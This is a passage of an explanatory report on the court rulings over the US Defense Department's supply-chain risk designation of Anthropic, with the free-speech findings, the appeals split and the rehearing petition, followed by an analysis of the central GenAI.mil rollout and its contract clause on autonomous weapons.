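Lin wrote that DOD could choose another vendor, but that its broader measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". She found that the measures violated the First Amendment, that Anthropic had not received the hearing it was due, and that the company did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk. The department conceded that it had made procedural errors.

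Lin also found that the government's behavior did not match its stated fears. Only days before calling the company a danger, Hegseth had threatened to use a law meant for essential suppliers. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April the government was discussing uses for Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and the National Security Agency had begun using it.

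The appeals court in Washington applied the broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law concerned the company's actions, not its motives. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department could not rely forever on an old version "trapped in amber". Katsas also held that Hegseth could cut ties completely instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

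Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deceptive acts of subversion and that Congress had not meant it to cover a company that openly enforced the terms of its contract. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that any technology vendor with license terms the department dislikes could now be at risk. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on (Thayer, 2026, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

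The courts' readings of the two laws can both be right because the laws' definitions differ, but their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term fully explains why DOD would stop buying Claude and keep it out of contractors' military systems, but not why Hegseth told contractors to end all business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that a department unhappy with a model can simply not buy it.

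The courts also left open whether DOD's tests can catch problems in new versions of a model. The appeals court is right that a new version of Claude could behave differently, but so could a new version of any company's model. DOD already tested each version of Claude before using it, and Lin noted that the record contained no explanation of why such tests would miss hidden biases or declining performance. If the tests would miss them, the department has the same problem with Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

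Anthropic remains barred from the department's supply chain. Michael said so publicly a week after Lin's ruling, while other parts of the administration were taking a softer line (Curi (2026), *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On October 13 the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive branch. The government was also expected to appeal the California ruling, so both cases could last for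 years.

### One decision for every component

Central control explains much of the speed of GenAI.mil's rollout. The CDAO replaced the services' separate security decisions, which had led to the NIPRGPT block, with one contract, one security authorization and one website. A small agency with no AI staff got the same tools on the same day as the Army. The services could probably have bought chatbots themselves, but it is unlikely that all of them would have done so in a single week.

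Uniform access also spreads mistakes. If an update made Gemini worse at reading regulations, every component would get the worse version at once, with no Army chatbot running an older model for comparison. Adding ChatGPT and Grok reduces this danger, as long as users compare the answers.

Hegseth's contract clause works the same way. It applies to every AI contract, so a military hospital that wants software to summarize patients' records can't accept a vendor that requires a promise not to use it for autonomous weapons. The hospital would lose nothing by making that promise, and the vendor's product may be the best one for patients.

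The decision to exclude Anthropic was also made centrally, but apparently not by the CDAO. The acquisition under secretary and the Chief Information Officer formally recommended it, relying on Michael's memo. Lin found that the memo contained the government's entire rationale. She described it as dealing with trust, control and the negotiations, not with how well Claude performed or how its replacements compared. The CDAO had the contract and the technical staff to provide that comparison.

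The secretary would have had the same powers without a central AI office, since the laws he used date from 2010 and 2018 and cover all kinds of information technology. An AI office could have added evidence about the two disputed uses. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the department had the means to test that claim on realistic missions. Poor results would have given DOD its own reason to forbid the use for now, whatever the contract allowed, while good results would have weakened the company's main technical objection. Neither side has published such a test.
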